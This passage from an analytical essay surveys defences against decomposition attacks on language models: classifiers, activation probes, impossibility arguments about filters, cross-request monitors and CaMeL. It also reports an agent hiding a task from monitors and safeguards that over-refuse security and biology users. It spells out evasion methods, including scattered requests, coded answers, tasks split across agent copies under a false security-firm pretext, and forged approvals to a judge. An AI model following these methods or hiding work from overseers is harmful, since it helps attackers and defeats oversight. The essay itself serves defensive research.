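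The more successful testers often reworded a harmful question until it sounded innocent, or drew out very long answers. Sharma and colleagues think these methods mostly exploited the grading, which awarded points for items on a checklist, and that many of the high-scoring answers would have been much less useful than an unguarded model's. These answers still matter for decomposition, because an innocent-sounding question had produced some of the content on the checklist, and an attacker who splits up a task needs only some of it from each answer.

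### Cheaper guards

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request across a longer, harmless text, so the input classifier missed it. They could also have the model answer in coded language that looked harmless to a classifier reading only the answer. The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It often caught the scattered requests too, because the model tended to put the fragments back together as it answered.

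The exchange classifier took 50 percent more compute to run than the two older classifiers. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues first added a classifier that needs less compute, which screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. They then replaced the screening classifier with a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, it produces thousands of internal numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Since the model has already computed the activations, this takes very little extra compute. For one medium-sized open model, they estimated that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

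Paid testers searched for universal jailbreaks against each design. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it produced answers to at least six of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
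| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are large and clear, but the differences in robustness are less certain because the counts are small. At the exchange classifier's rate, 198,000 attempts should yield between one and two serious jailbreaks on average, so finding one in the final system doesn't show that it is safer. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

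Google has also deployed probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that check requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for attempts to get help with cyberattacks. The probe the researchers chose cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a second copy of the language model prompted to act as a classifier.

| Kind of traffic | Probe | Language model as classifier |
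|---|---|---|
| *Harmless, but flagged* | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary coding requests with very long texts attached | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Single questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Longer conversations about security | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| *Harmful, but missed* | | |
| Plain requests for help with an attack | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations that gradually become harmful | 26.3% | 13.5% |
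| Requests with known jailbreaks added | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests that an AI model rewrote to hide their purpose | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Combining the probe with the language model gave a lower overall error than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide. The probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8 percent of requests to the language model. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the safeguard.

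The newest results are from Reflection AI, an American developer. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on about a million labelled passages from sessions in which AI agents worked on computer tasks. The probe caught 93.1 percent of the harmful passages in a test set, while Kimi K3, a large language model used as a monitor, caught 72.7 percent. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the service's output by 4.8 percent, or by 0.6 percent if it had its own graphics processor.

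Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks that had got past the main model's own safeguards. If the probe had been running, the attack success rate would have fallen from 8.27 to 0.56 percent. For 16 of the 88 harmful goals, the probe missed at least one successful attack. The attacking program had never faced the probe, so it could not have learned to avoid it.

### Which honest users the guards refuse

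An average refusal rate of 0.05 percent is a poor guide to how often people who work close to the forbidden subjects are refused. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions. Google's probe flagged harmless questions about security almost ten times as often as ordinary coding requests. Reflection AI's probe flagged 5.44 percent of the harmless sessions in its main test, which included many close to the boundary, but only 0.56 percent of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions.

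Google's developers chose this balance deliberately. When they set the probe's threshold, they counted a wrongful flag on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a harmless security question. They reasoned that a service must almost never interrupt unrelated work, but can occasionally make a mistake about a security question. This is sensible for a service with millions of users, but it puts most of the burden of wrongful flags on people who ask harmless security questions.

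### Why a perfect classifier would miss decomposition

All these tests measure how well a classifier finds text labelled harmful. In decomposition, none of the pieces has that label. Alfano and colleagues, for example, count a technique with both good and bad uses, such as scanning a network, as harmful only if the purpose is malicious. If an attacker asks for one such technique in a conversation that gives no sign of the purpose, the correct label is "harmless", so even a perfect classifier would let the request through.

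Better training can therefore lower the share of harmful passages that the probe misses, currently 6.9 percent, without making decomposition any harder. The guards offer some protection when all the pieces are in one conversation, because the main model receives the earlier messages along with each new one, and a guard that reads the model's input has access to them too. If the attacker starts a new conversation, the guard receives only the new messages.

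A provider could also label the individual pieces as harmful, but the guard would then refuse both the attacker and everyone who sends a matched benign request. Some researchers have tried to prove that no filter can avoid such problems.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three arguments against relying on filters. It uses "censorship" for any method of restricting what goes into or comes out of a model. A filter leaves permissible text unchanged and replaces any other text with a permissible one, such as a refusal. Most of the arguments concern semantic filters, which judge what a text means rather than whether it contains certain words.

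The first argument uses a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code looks, that some programs have and others lack. Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has such a property. Being malicious is one, if it can be defined precisely. Language models write programs, so no filter can judge all their output correctly.

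A program that performs a calculation and then deletes the user's files is harmless if the calculation never ends. A filter that always judged such programs correctly could also be used to determine whether any calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. They argue that the difficulty remains in practice, and point to malware detection, where attackers keep changing their programs to avoid being recognised. But people still find antivirus software useful, even though malware detection is undecidable in general. Control-flow integrity (CFI) is useful too, although working out where every pointer may lead is also undecidable. The theorem rules out a filter that is right about every program, but it doesn't determine how often a filter will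 be wrong about the programs people actually request.

### Answers in disguise

The second argument applies even when all texts have a limited length. It rests on an assumption about the model and a principle about meaning:

- If a user describes a way of transforming text, the model can apply it to its answer. Instead of x, it outputs g(x), where g is the transformation.
- If x is impermissible, then g(x) is also impermissible for a user who can reverse g. A forbidden text remains forbidden in translation or in code.

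Glukhov and colleagues derive from these that a filter must permit either everything or nothing if it checks only the output and has no information about which transformations the user can reverse.

In the museum example, the chatbot must not reveal that the prize is in room 17, but it may say when the café closes. A reversible code can swap "The prize is in room 17" with "The café closes at five". If the player has told the chatbot to use that code, the sentence about the café reveals the room. The filter checks only this sentence, which isn't enough to rule out the code, so under the second principle it must block the sentence. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted sentence, so the filter must block them all. The general proof pairs a set of forbidden texts with an equally large set of permitted ones. Such a pairing exists whenever there is at least one text of each kind.

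The proof assumes that a filter must block any text that could be a coded message. In practice, a sentence about closing times is almost never code, and a filter can go by what is likely. The theorem also applies only to filters that check the output alone. Glukhov and colleagues note that the strict result no longer holds if the filter can also see the request, because the user has to describe the code somewhere. They add that judging a complicated request can be as hard as judging a program.

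Later events supported both the theorem and this exception. Attackers used coded answers to get past Anthropic's output classifier. The exchange classifier, which also reads the request, made this harder but not impossible.

How well the assumption about the model holds is an empirical question. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks that broke up the request and disguised the answer, using difficult science questions on Claude Opus 4. Accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one jailbreak and to 32.3 percent with the other. They expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less. Glukhov and colleagues had already predicted that models with tools for running code would come closer to meeting the assumption.

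### Forbidden results from permitted answers

The third argument concerns decomposition itself, which Glukhov and colleagues call mosaic prompting. They write a forbidden text w as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ),

where the e's are permissible pieces and S is the structure that joins them. The attacker requests each piece in a separate conversation and assembles them according to S. A filter can check that every piece is in P, but it never sees S or the other pieces. This works without any code or disguise, and it affects filters that look for particular words as well as those that judge meaning.

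Taken to the extreme, the argument proves that any filter that permits at least two different answers can leak anything. The two answers can stand for 0 and 1, so each answer can carry one bit of a forbidden text. At eight bits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 requests. The method also assumes that the model follows the instructions perfectly and that no filter blocks them. The argument shows that a complete guarantee is impossible, but few attackers would bother with the method.

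The attack is more practical with larger pieces, but the attacker has to know the structure. Glukhov and colleagues use the alphabet as an example. Any chatbot will supply all 26 letters, which are enough to write any dangerous text, but only for someone who already knows what to write. The danger depends on how much of the necessary knowledge is in the pieces and how much in S. Someone writing a computer program may know how the parts fit together and lack only the parts, while in other tasks the plan may be hardest to obtain. The third argument doesn't establish which tasks are of which kind, or whether a harmful task has an indispensable part that the provider could withhold.

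Glukhov and colleagues consider a filter safe from such attacks only if it limits requests and answers to a fixed, approved list and the provider has checked every combination of them. The model would then be little more than a large lookup table. They conclude that providers should treat misuse as a computer security problem and turn to methods such as access control and user monitoring.

### Forcing an answer and inferring one

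*Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, a later paper by Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), proposes a way to measure how much information leaks, which a proof that leaks are possible doesn't show. The paper distinguishes two kinds of adversary. A security adversary tries to force the model to produce a particular forbidden output, as in a jailbreak, and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary wants to know something forbidden, doesn't care whether any single answer contains it, and can partly succeed.

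The measure compares how strongly the adversary believes in the correct answer to a forbidden question before and after talking to the model. If these probabilities are p(before) and p(after), the leakage is

p(after) × log(p(after) / p(before)).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The logarithm alone would measure how many times more likely the correct answer now seems to the adversary, so it would score a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 the same as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Only the second rise leaves the adversary nearly certain, and multiplying by p(after) gives it more weight.

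| Case | Before | After | Logarithm of the ratio | Leakage in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary becomes nearly certain | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| Adversary still has almost no idea | 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| Museum, after the list of north-facing rooms | 1/40 | 1/12 | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| Museum, after all three lists | 1/40 | 1 | 3.69 | 3.69 |

The museum example also shows why measuring each answer separately isn't enough. The list of rooms with a clock leaks 0.17 nats to a player who has seen neither of the other answers, and the list of rooms that open before nine leaks 0.25. Measured this way, the three answers leak 0.52 nats in total, but together they leak 3.69, about seven times as much.

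Glukhov and colleagues used the measure to compare decomposition with PAIR, an automated method for finding jailbreaks. Small language models attacked a larger one by questioning it, with a filter on its input and output. The forbidden questions came from a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological and chemical weapons, and the researchers kept only those that the filter flagged as unsafe. An attack typically involved six exchanges.

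| Attacking model | Method | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack, biology / chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Decomposition | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | PAIR | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| Llama 8B | Decomposition | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| Llama 8B | PAIR | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

Decomposition leaked more information in all four comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in three. It also set off the filter less often. For scale, an attacker who starts with a one-in-four guess and becomes 81 percent sure of the correct answer has gained about 0.95 nats.

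These results show that a filter can block a question and still let its answer out in pieces. They are weaker evidence about real harm. In a multiple-choice test, the attacker only has to recognise the right answer among a few options, whereas someone carrying out a dangerous process has to produce that answer and many others, then do the practical work. Glukhov and colleagues themselves call the questions a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They also point out that PAIR may have been at a disadvantage because it had to get the filtered model to answer the forbidden question outright.

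### The price of a guarantee

If leakage can be measured, a provider could try to limit it. Glukhov and colleagues propose a standard that caps the expected leakage about a forbidden question at ε (epsilon), whatever k requests an adversary sends. The cap must hold for every adversary in a specified class, defined by what they might believe beforehand.

When the requests come from separate conversations, the safeguard can't take the earlier ones into account. Glukhov and colleagues show that if it limits the leakage from each answer to ε, then k answers leak at most kε plus a term that reflects how the answers depend on one another. Even if that term is zero, when an adversary can ask ten times as many questions, a provider must make the limit for each answer ten times stricter to keep the total constant.

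One safeguard that meets the standard for single answers gives the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns a blank. To find t, the provider divides the leakage limit, ε, by the most a single answer could leak. If an answer could leak at most 2 nats and the limit is 0.1, t is 0.05, and users get a real answer one time in twenty. To keep the total for ten requests at 0.1, the provider must lower the limit for each to 0.01, and users get a real answer one time in two hundred. Honest users get blanks as often as attackers do, so the service loses usefulness in proportion to the share of answers that are blank.

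A more sophisticated safeguard might do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit that applies to all of them. An honest user can learn at most ε plus two other amounts. The first is the uncertainty that would remain about the honest user's question if the adversary's question were already answered. The second is what the adversary would learn from the answer about permissible conclusions. Someone who asks about the café can therefore learn a great deal, because knowing where the prize is reveals nothing about closing times. But if an honest user needs to know exactly what the adversary wants to know, the first amount is zero, and the safeguard can't inform the user without also informing the adversary.

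This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't mean that every safeguard makes a service much less useful. A provider can apply the strict limit to a few dangerous subjects and leave the rest alone. The standard is hard to implement, because the provider must specify which conclusions are forbidden and what adversaries may already believe. That is feasible for a multiple-choice test but much harder for open-ended research.

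Anthropic's recent models show a similar trade-off in practice. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the classifiers on Fable 5 cover much of cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. A weaker model then answers, so a false alarm is less disruptive to the user than a refusal would be. Outside testers in a bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

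In biology, this protection severely restricted honest users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model launched with almost all biology questions blocked, because harmful and beneficial research often look the same. In August the company retrained the classifier, and about 85 percent fewer biology requests were passed to the weaker model. Most of the improvement was for students and everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biologists. Retraining had helped users whose questions differed from an attacker's, and Anthropic planned to verify the identities of users whose questions were the same and give them separate access.

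Anthropic has also given up some of the privacy that makes single-request safeguards attractive. When it released Fable 5 in June, it announced that it would keep all traffic on its most capable class of models, including traffic from business customers, for 30 days. One reason it gave was to defend against attacks that extend over many requests.

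## The case for inferring intent across many requests

Anthropic had already dealt with one such attack. In mid-September 2025 it noticed suspicious activity by a group that it believed worked for the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explains how the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attempts succeeded.

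The attackers had written a program that split each break-in into technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and handed these to separate copies of Claude. Anthropic calls these tasks "small, seemingly innocent". The attackers also told Claude that it worked for a security firm and was doing defensive testing. Their program kept track of the plan and combined the results, so the copies of Claude worked without being told the real purpose. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. People stepped in only for major decisions, such as whether to move from scouting a network to breaking in.

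The argument for monitoring across requests is that an attack split into harmless-looking tasks is hard to recognise in any one task but leaves a pattern across the series. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as stitching together evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic reports that it eventually detected one such attack because the activity was sustained. It then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. The attackers had already entered several organisations' systems before they were detected.

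A later study by Anthropic staff suggests that the way attackers connect their steps is a better sign of danger than the steps themselves. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. The espionage group scored 100, although it used 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. The group stood out because its agents chained the techniques into a complete operation. Honest security testers chain techniques too, and the study can't show how well a provider could tell them from attackers, because it included only banned accounts.

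Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals, had since adopted the group's way of working.

### Reading a conversation as a whole

A monitor's task is easiest when all the pieces arrive in the same conversation. A sequential monitor is a second language model that rereads the conversation whenever something new arrives and judges whether the requests together serve a harmful goal. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed one in 2025 and built a test set for it, which Pramod and colleagues later reused. The test set has 582 harmful tasks, each split into requests that look innocuous, and 583 harmless sequences for comparison. The monitor receives the requests one by one and succeeds if it raises the alarm no later than the request that puts the harmful goal within reach.

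Yueh-Han and colleagues found that even cheap models did this well, though the models recognised fewer attacks when unrelated harmless requests came in between. The monitor's price matters because it rereads so much. In a conversation of 72 equally long messages, a monitor that rereads everything after each message reads 1 + 2 + … + 72 = 2,628 messages, compared with 72 if it reads each message once. Pramod and colleagues confirmed that small models can detect decomposition attacks.

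Reflection AI's probe does not have to reread the conversation. Alfano and colleagues gave it a small, fixed-size memory that it updates with every token, so the compute per token stays the same however long the conversation gets. In an example they selected, a user presents destroying a company's billing records as a routine part of shutting down a system. The probe did not flag the opening request, to check which machines were involved, but it did flag the request to overwrite the records. Kimi K3, which also had the earlier messages, missed it.

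Long conversations also give a monitor more chances to be wrong. A monitor with a one-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm at each of 200 independent steps would interrupt about 2 percent of harmless sessions. Alfano and colleagues therefore set the probe's threshold by the share of whole sessions it flags, not the share of steps. They also found that the probe and every alternative they tested did worse when more text came before the passage being judged, although the longer sessions also differed in content.

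### When a conversation turns harmful

In October 2026, Pramod and colleagues at Oxford published the broadest comparison of such monitors so far. They had a language model turn Yueh-Han's requests into full conversations between a user, an agent and its tools. They added versions with harmless requests mixed in, versions in which the agent refuses partway through, and a separate set of attacks through planted text. They tested 17 monitor configurations on the resulting benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts.

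Each monitor gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10 as the conversation proceeds, and the highest score counts as the score for the whole conversation. The usual summary of such scores is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three harmful conversations score 9, 7 and 4, and four harmless ones score 6, 3, 2 and 1. The harmful conversation scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs, all except the pair of 4 and 6, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

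The better monitors' score of 0.95 on decomposition is an AUC, which doesn't measure how early a monitor raises the alarm. An alarm raised after the agent has sent off stolen data counts as much as one raised before.

Pramod and colleagues therefore marked a harm window in each harmful conversation,

W = [E, O_exec],

where E is the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful and O_exec is the one in which it carries out the user's overall goal. In one example, an agent helps a user steal passwords from a company's staff. It drafts a deceptive e-mail in message 14, commits to sending it in message 25, and passes the stolen data to the attacker in message 68. The window runs from 25 to 68. The monitor gets credit only if its first alarm falls inside the window.

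The table gives results for monitors built on Google's Gemma 4 model, with thresholds that flag at most 10 percent of harmless conversations.

| What the monitor does | AUC | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the agent's current message | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Reads everything and judges what the requests add up to | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| Reads everything and judges the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
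| Has one model quote suspicious passages and another score them | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |
| Uses the simplest prompt by Yueh-Han and colleagues | 0.95 | 94% | 14% |

Even the best monitor placed its first alarm correctly in only half of the harmful conversations. These figures are somewhat inflated, because Pramod and colleagues chose the best thresholds on the same data they used for scoring. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand, the figures in the last column fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

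Nearly all the misplaced alarms came too early, some only slightly. The monitor that judges what the requests add up to often reacted to the user's message just before the agent committed to anything. Accepting alarms up to four messages early raised the results of the five monitors checked by 14 to 27 points. Other alarms came during preparatory steps that caused no harm themselves.

Whether an early alarm is a failure depends on what the provider does with it. The user in these conversations had a harmful goal, so a provider that uses alarms to alert a human reviewer might welcome the early warning. If the alarm ends the conversation automatically, the provider is cutting people off for what they are predicted to do, and a wrong prediction does much more harm.

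With most of the models tested, even monitors that judge the agent's actions flagged 28 to 48 percent of conversations in which the agent refused at the point where it would otherwise have first committed to harm. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing wrong, but a provider trying to infer the user's intent might count many of them as correct.

The monitor in the first row of the table read only the current message and still caught 78 percent of the attacks. In many of these conversations, the agent must have done something that looked harmful by itself, such as sending a deceptive e-mail. The benchmark is easier in this respect than a task in which every step looks harmless by itself, and memory could help more or less on such a task.

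Where each window begins is partly a matter of judgement. In the example, another rater might have started the window at message 14, when the agent drafted the e-mail. Language models marked the starting points, and when a different model repeated the work on 40 conversations, it chose the same message in 67.5 percent of them. The transcripts are also fixed, so the results don't show how well the monitors would work against an attacker who adapts to them.

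### One user's history

An attacker can put each piece in a new conversation, so a monitor may also need a record of what the same user asked earlier. In their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues compared two ways of keeping such a record. A rolling window holds the user's most recent requests, fewer than a hundred in total. A suspicion buffer holds up to 30 requests that a filter scored as most harmful, however old they are.

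If the player in the museum example asks a hundred questions about the café between consecutive questions about the rooms, a rolling window of fifty requests never contains two room questions at once. The buffer can keep all three room questions if the filter scores them as at least slightly more suspicious than the café questions.

How much the buffer helped depended heavily on the model reading it. With Llama-3-70B, a general-purpose model, the AUC rose from 0.71 for separate requests to 0.86 for a user's buffer. With a much smaller model that Brown and colleagues had trained to recognise these attacks, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Large numbers of harmless requests still increased false alarms with both models.

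Hills and colleagues (2026), cited by Pramod and colleagues, studied an agent that spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors that were only given more of the history missed the task, and only one that tracked how suspicion built up caught it. More history seems to help mainly when something picks out the parts that matter.

All of this assumes that the provider knows which requests come from the same person, but accounts don't reliably show this. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A record kept under that key could mix the criminals' requests with the company's, and a ban would block the company too. Conversely, Anthropic found several clusters of criminal activity that seemed unrelated, each with its own tools and methods, and concluded that they belonged to one operation.

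### Finding related requests in different accounts

The monitor in the 2026 paper by Brown and colleagues compares requests from all accounts as they arrive. It handles each one in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Another model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
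3. The system looks for the most similar cluster of earlier requests. If e is the new embedding and c_j is the centre of cluster j, it picks the cluster with the largest inner product ⟨e, c_j⟩. If even that value is below a set limit, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the existing one and shifts the centre slightly.
4. The system decides whether to consult a second judge, a language model that reads the new request next to the most suspicious earlier ones in the cluster. It does so if the request looks suspicious enough by itself, or if the cluster has gathered enough evidence from separate sessions. The judge then allows or refuses the request. If the system doesn't consult the judge, the request goes through.

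The system measures the evidence in a cluster by adding up the highest scores among its requests. It also requires a minimum number of requests above a certain score, so that one alarming request can't decide the result alone.

In the museum example, the three friends' questions come from different phones and score 0.20, 0.30 and 0.25, each far too low for an ordinary monitor to refuse. All three ask which rooms have some feature, so they end up in the same cluster. If the limit on the sum of the three highest scores is 0.70, their total of 0.75 exceeds it. The second judge then evaluates the questions together and may detect that they match the clue.

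The method relies on the pieces of an attack sharing something, such as traces of the same target. It is fast enough for live use because the system compares each request with a limited number of cluster centres rather than every earlier conversation, and rarely consults the second judge. About 99 percent of requests took hardly any longer than with an ordinary monitor.

To test it, Brown and colleagues built an attack that resembles the espionage campaign. A weaker model that knew the goal gave separate copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 narrow tasks worded as ordinary engineering work. Together, the models solved security exercises that the weaker model could not solve alone. An ordinary monitor caught this attack only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack. The team then hid the attack's conversations among ten or a hundred times as many harmless ones from coding agents and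 web tasks. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary (best result) | 55% | 1.47% |

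The monitor also detected campaigns about 30 percent earlier, which matters because the last stages of an attack do the most damage. But refusing one request may not end a campaign, because the attackers can try again from another account.

Brown and colleagues report that the advantage over ordinary monitors persists but narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table doesn't clearly show the narrowing. The gap is 6 to 12 percentage points in the smaller test and about 11 in the larger one, and the rates of wrongful refusal differ between the tests. On a real service, harmful conversations are probably much rarer than one in a hundred, so the advantage there could be smaller than in either test.

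Even with a wrongful refusal rate of 1.47 percent, the monitor would refuse something in 14,700 of a million harmless conversations. If ten campaigns were hidden among them, it would catch six or seven. Anthropic's newest classifiers refused about 0.05 percent of real traffic, or 500 in a million. The harmless conversations in the test came from general collections of coding and web tasks, so the monitor's rate for people who work in security could be considerably higher.

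### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They could read its suspicion scores, see which cluster each request joined, reset its memory and open new accounts. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names.

They exposed two main weaknesses. Changing vocabulary could scatter one attack across several neighbouring clusters, which delayed the second judge. Ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues responded by letting each request draw on a set of related clusters, removing duplicates, and ranking the remaining evidence by how suspicious it was.

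The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which the testers split a task within one conversation, and 528 of the 644 in which they tried to mislead the second judge, for example with forged approvals. It was also more likely to flag a request when related activity had built up in other sessions. This also helped it catch ordinary jailbreaks, though nobody had designed it to do so. People looking for a jailbreak tend to try many versions of the same idea, and new account names don't hide the resemblance. The monitor kept changing during these tests, so the results are a better guide to its weaknesses than to the strength of the final version.

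Brown and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem, since an attacker who works hard enough to disguise the pieces can still complete part of a task. Sun and colleagues add that stateful monitors have done well in tests where they could see the history of requests across which the attacker shared answers, but that a provider can't count on seeing that history when nothing links the accounts.

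### Privacy and wrongful suspicion

To connect requests, a provider has to store and compare them. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", which especially fits a system that works across accounts. The system's second judge reads excerpts from several people's conversations together, so someone's messages may be inspected because a stranger asked about something similar.

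Storing data for less time protects privacy but weakens the monitor. A provider that deletes everything after 30 days, the period Anthropic chose for its most capable models, can't connect a request to one from six weeks earlier.

As with single-request classifiers, wrongful suspicion most affects people whose honest work looks like an attack. A company may hire a tester to scan its network, look for weaknesses and find out which passwords work. The espionage group asked Claude for the same things and posed as such a tester. A longer history may not distinguish the tester from the attacker, because the main difference is whether the network's owner gave permission, and the conversation may contain no proof of that.

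Some researchers have already run into this problem within a single conversation. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that once Claude's safeguards objected to something in a session, they could reject even a simple follow-up message, forcing security researchers to start over. A developer building ordinary business software complained on OpenAI's forum, in a post titled *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, that a warning didn't identify the request that had caused it, so the developer didn't know what to change. Although these individual complaints don't show how common such mistakes are, they illustrate a difficulty specific to judging histories, where the user may not know which part counted against them.

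The best reply from defenders is that ordinary monitors make more mistakes for the same level of protection. In the larger test by Brown and colleagues, the monitor that compared accounts caught 85 percent of campaigns while wrongly refusing something in 4.30 percent of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor did so in 9.01 percent when set to catch as many campaigns. Per million harmless conversations, that is 43,000 with a wrongful refusal instead of 90,100. Both numbers are far too high for a public service, but anyone who wants that level of detection has a reason to prefer the monitor that compares accounts.

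Context can also count in a user's favour. Brown and colleagues told the second judge not to refuse requests merely because they mention vulnerabilities, and to allow material that is defensive, educational or isolated. They also acknowledge in the instructions that the test policy is deliberately conservative and may block legitimate defensive work. Most requests never reach the second judge, which is itself a program, and this limits the loss of privacy. However, a provider that investigates the judge's alarms will eventually need people to read the conversations.

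Providers also try to limit the harm from mistakes. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company may temporarily limit access while it reviews suspicious activity. It acknowledges that this will sometimes affect legitimate security research, but expects the checks to affect only a small portion of traffic. OpenAI and Anthropic both let security professionals apply for verified access with looser restrictions. Anthropic's scheme is also open to independent researchers and bug bounty hunters. Those who haven't applied can only appeal. OpenAI advises users whose clearly harmless requests are repeatedly blocked to contact support, because marking a single response as a mistake doesn't immediately lift the checks on an account.

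## The case for restricting which steps may be combined

A monitor has to infer what a series of requests is for, and honest security work can look just like an attack. Another approach is to restrict the steps, whatever their purpose. The operator, the company that runs an agent, places a program between the model and its tools. This program checks each tool call against rules about which calls may follow which and what data may reach them. It blocks any call that breaks a rule, regardless of what text the model has read.

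Restricting which steps may be combined is the safeguard most similar to control-flow integrity (CFI), which also checks each step against a set of permitted ones. This approach suits agents better than chatbots because a program can check the name and arguments of a tool call, and an answer in ordinary prose has neither.

Most of these designs protect an honest user from planted text. In that case the user's request is the standard, because the agent should do only what the user asked.

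### How CaMeL works

The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on an arrangement of two language models that the programmer Simon Willison described in 2023. The privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools, but never reads e-mails, web pages or other outside text. The quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools.

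This arrangement had a gap, which Willison (2025) illustrates in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return a different one. The agent then takes exactly the steps it planned, but sends the document to the attacker. Data-only attacks get past CFI in the same way, without changing the program's path.

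CaMeL closes the gap by tracking the data as well as the steps:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program determines which tools run, in what order, and where each result goes. At this point the system has not read any outside text.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When it needs a fact from outside text, the quarantined model extracts it in a prescribed format, such as an e-mail address. The interpreter stores the result without showing it to the privileged model.
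3. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to each value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. Anything derived from untrusted text also counts as untrusted.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written in advance examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call. The system can also ask the user to approve a call that the policy would otherwise deny.

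Steps 3 and 4 are information-flow control, which *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) traces to computer security research of the 1970s. Both steps work even if planted text completely fools the quarantined model, because the tags don't depend on that model's judgement.

### A mail agent

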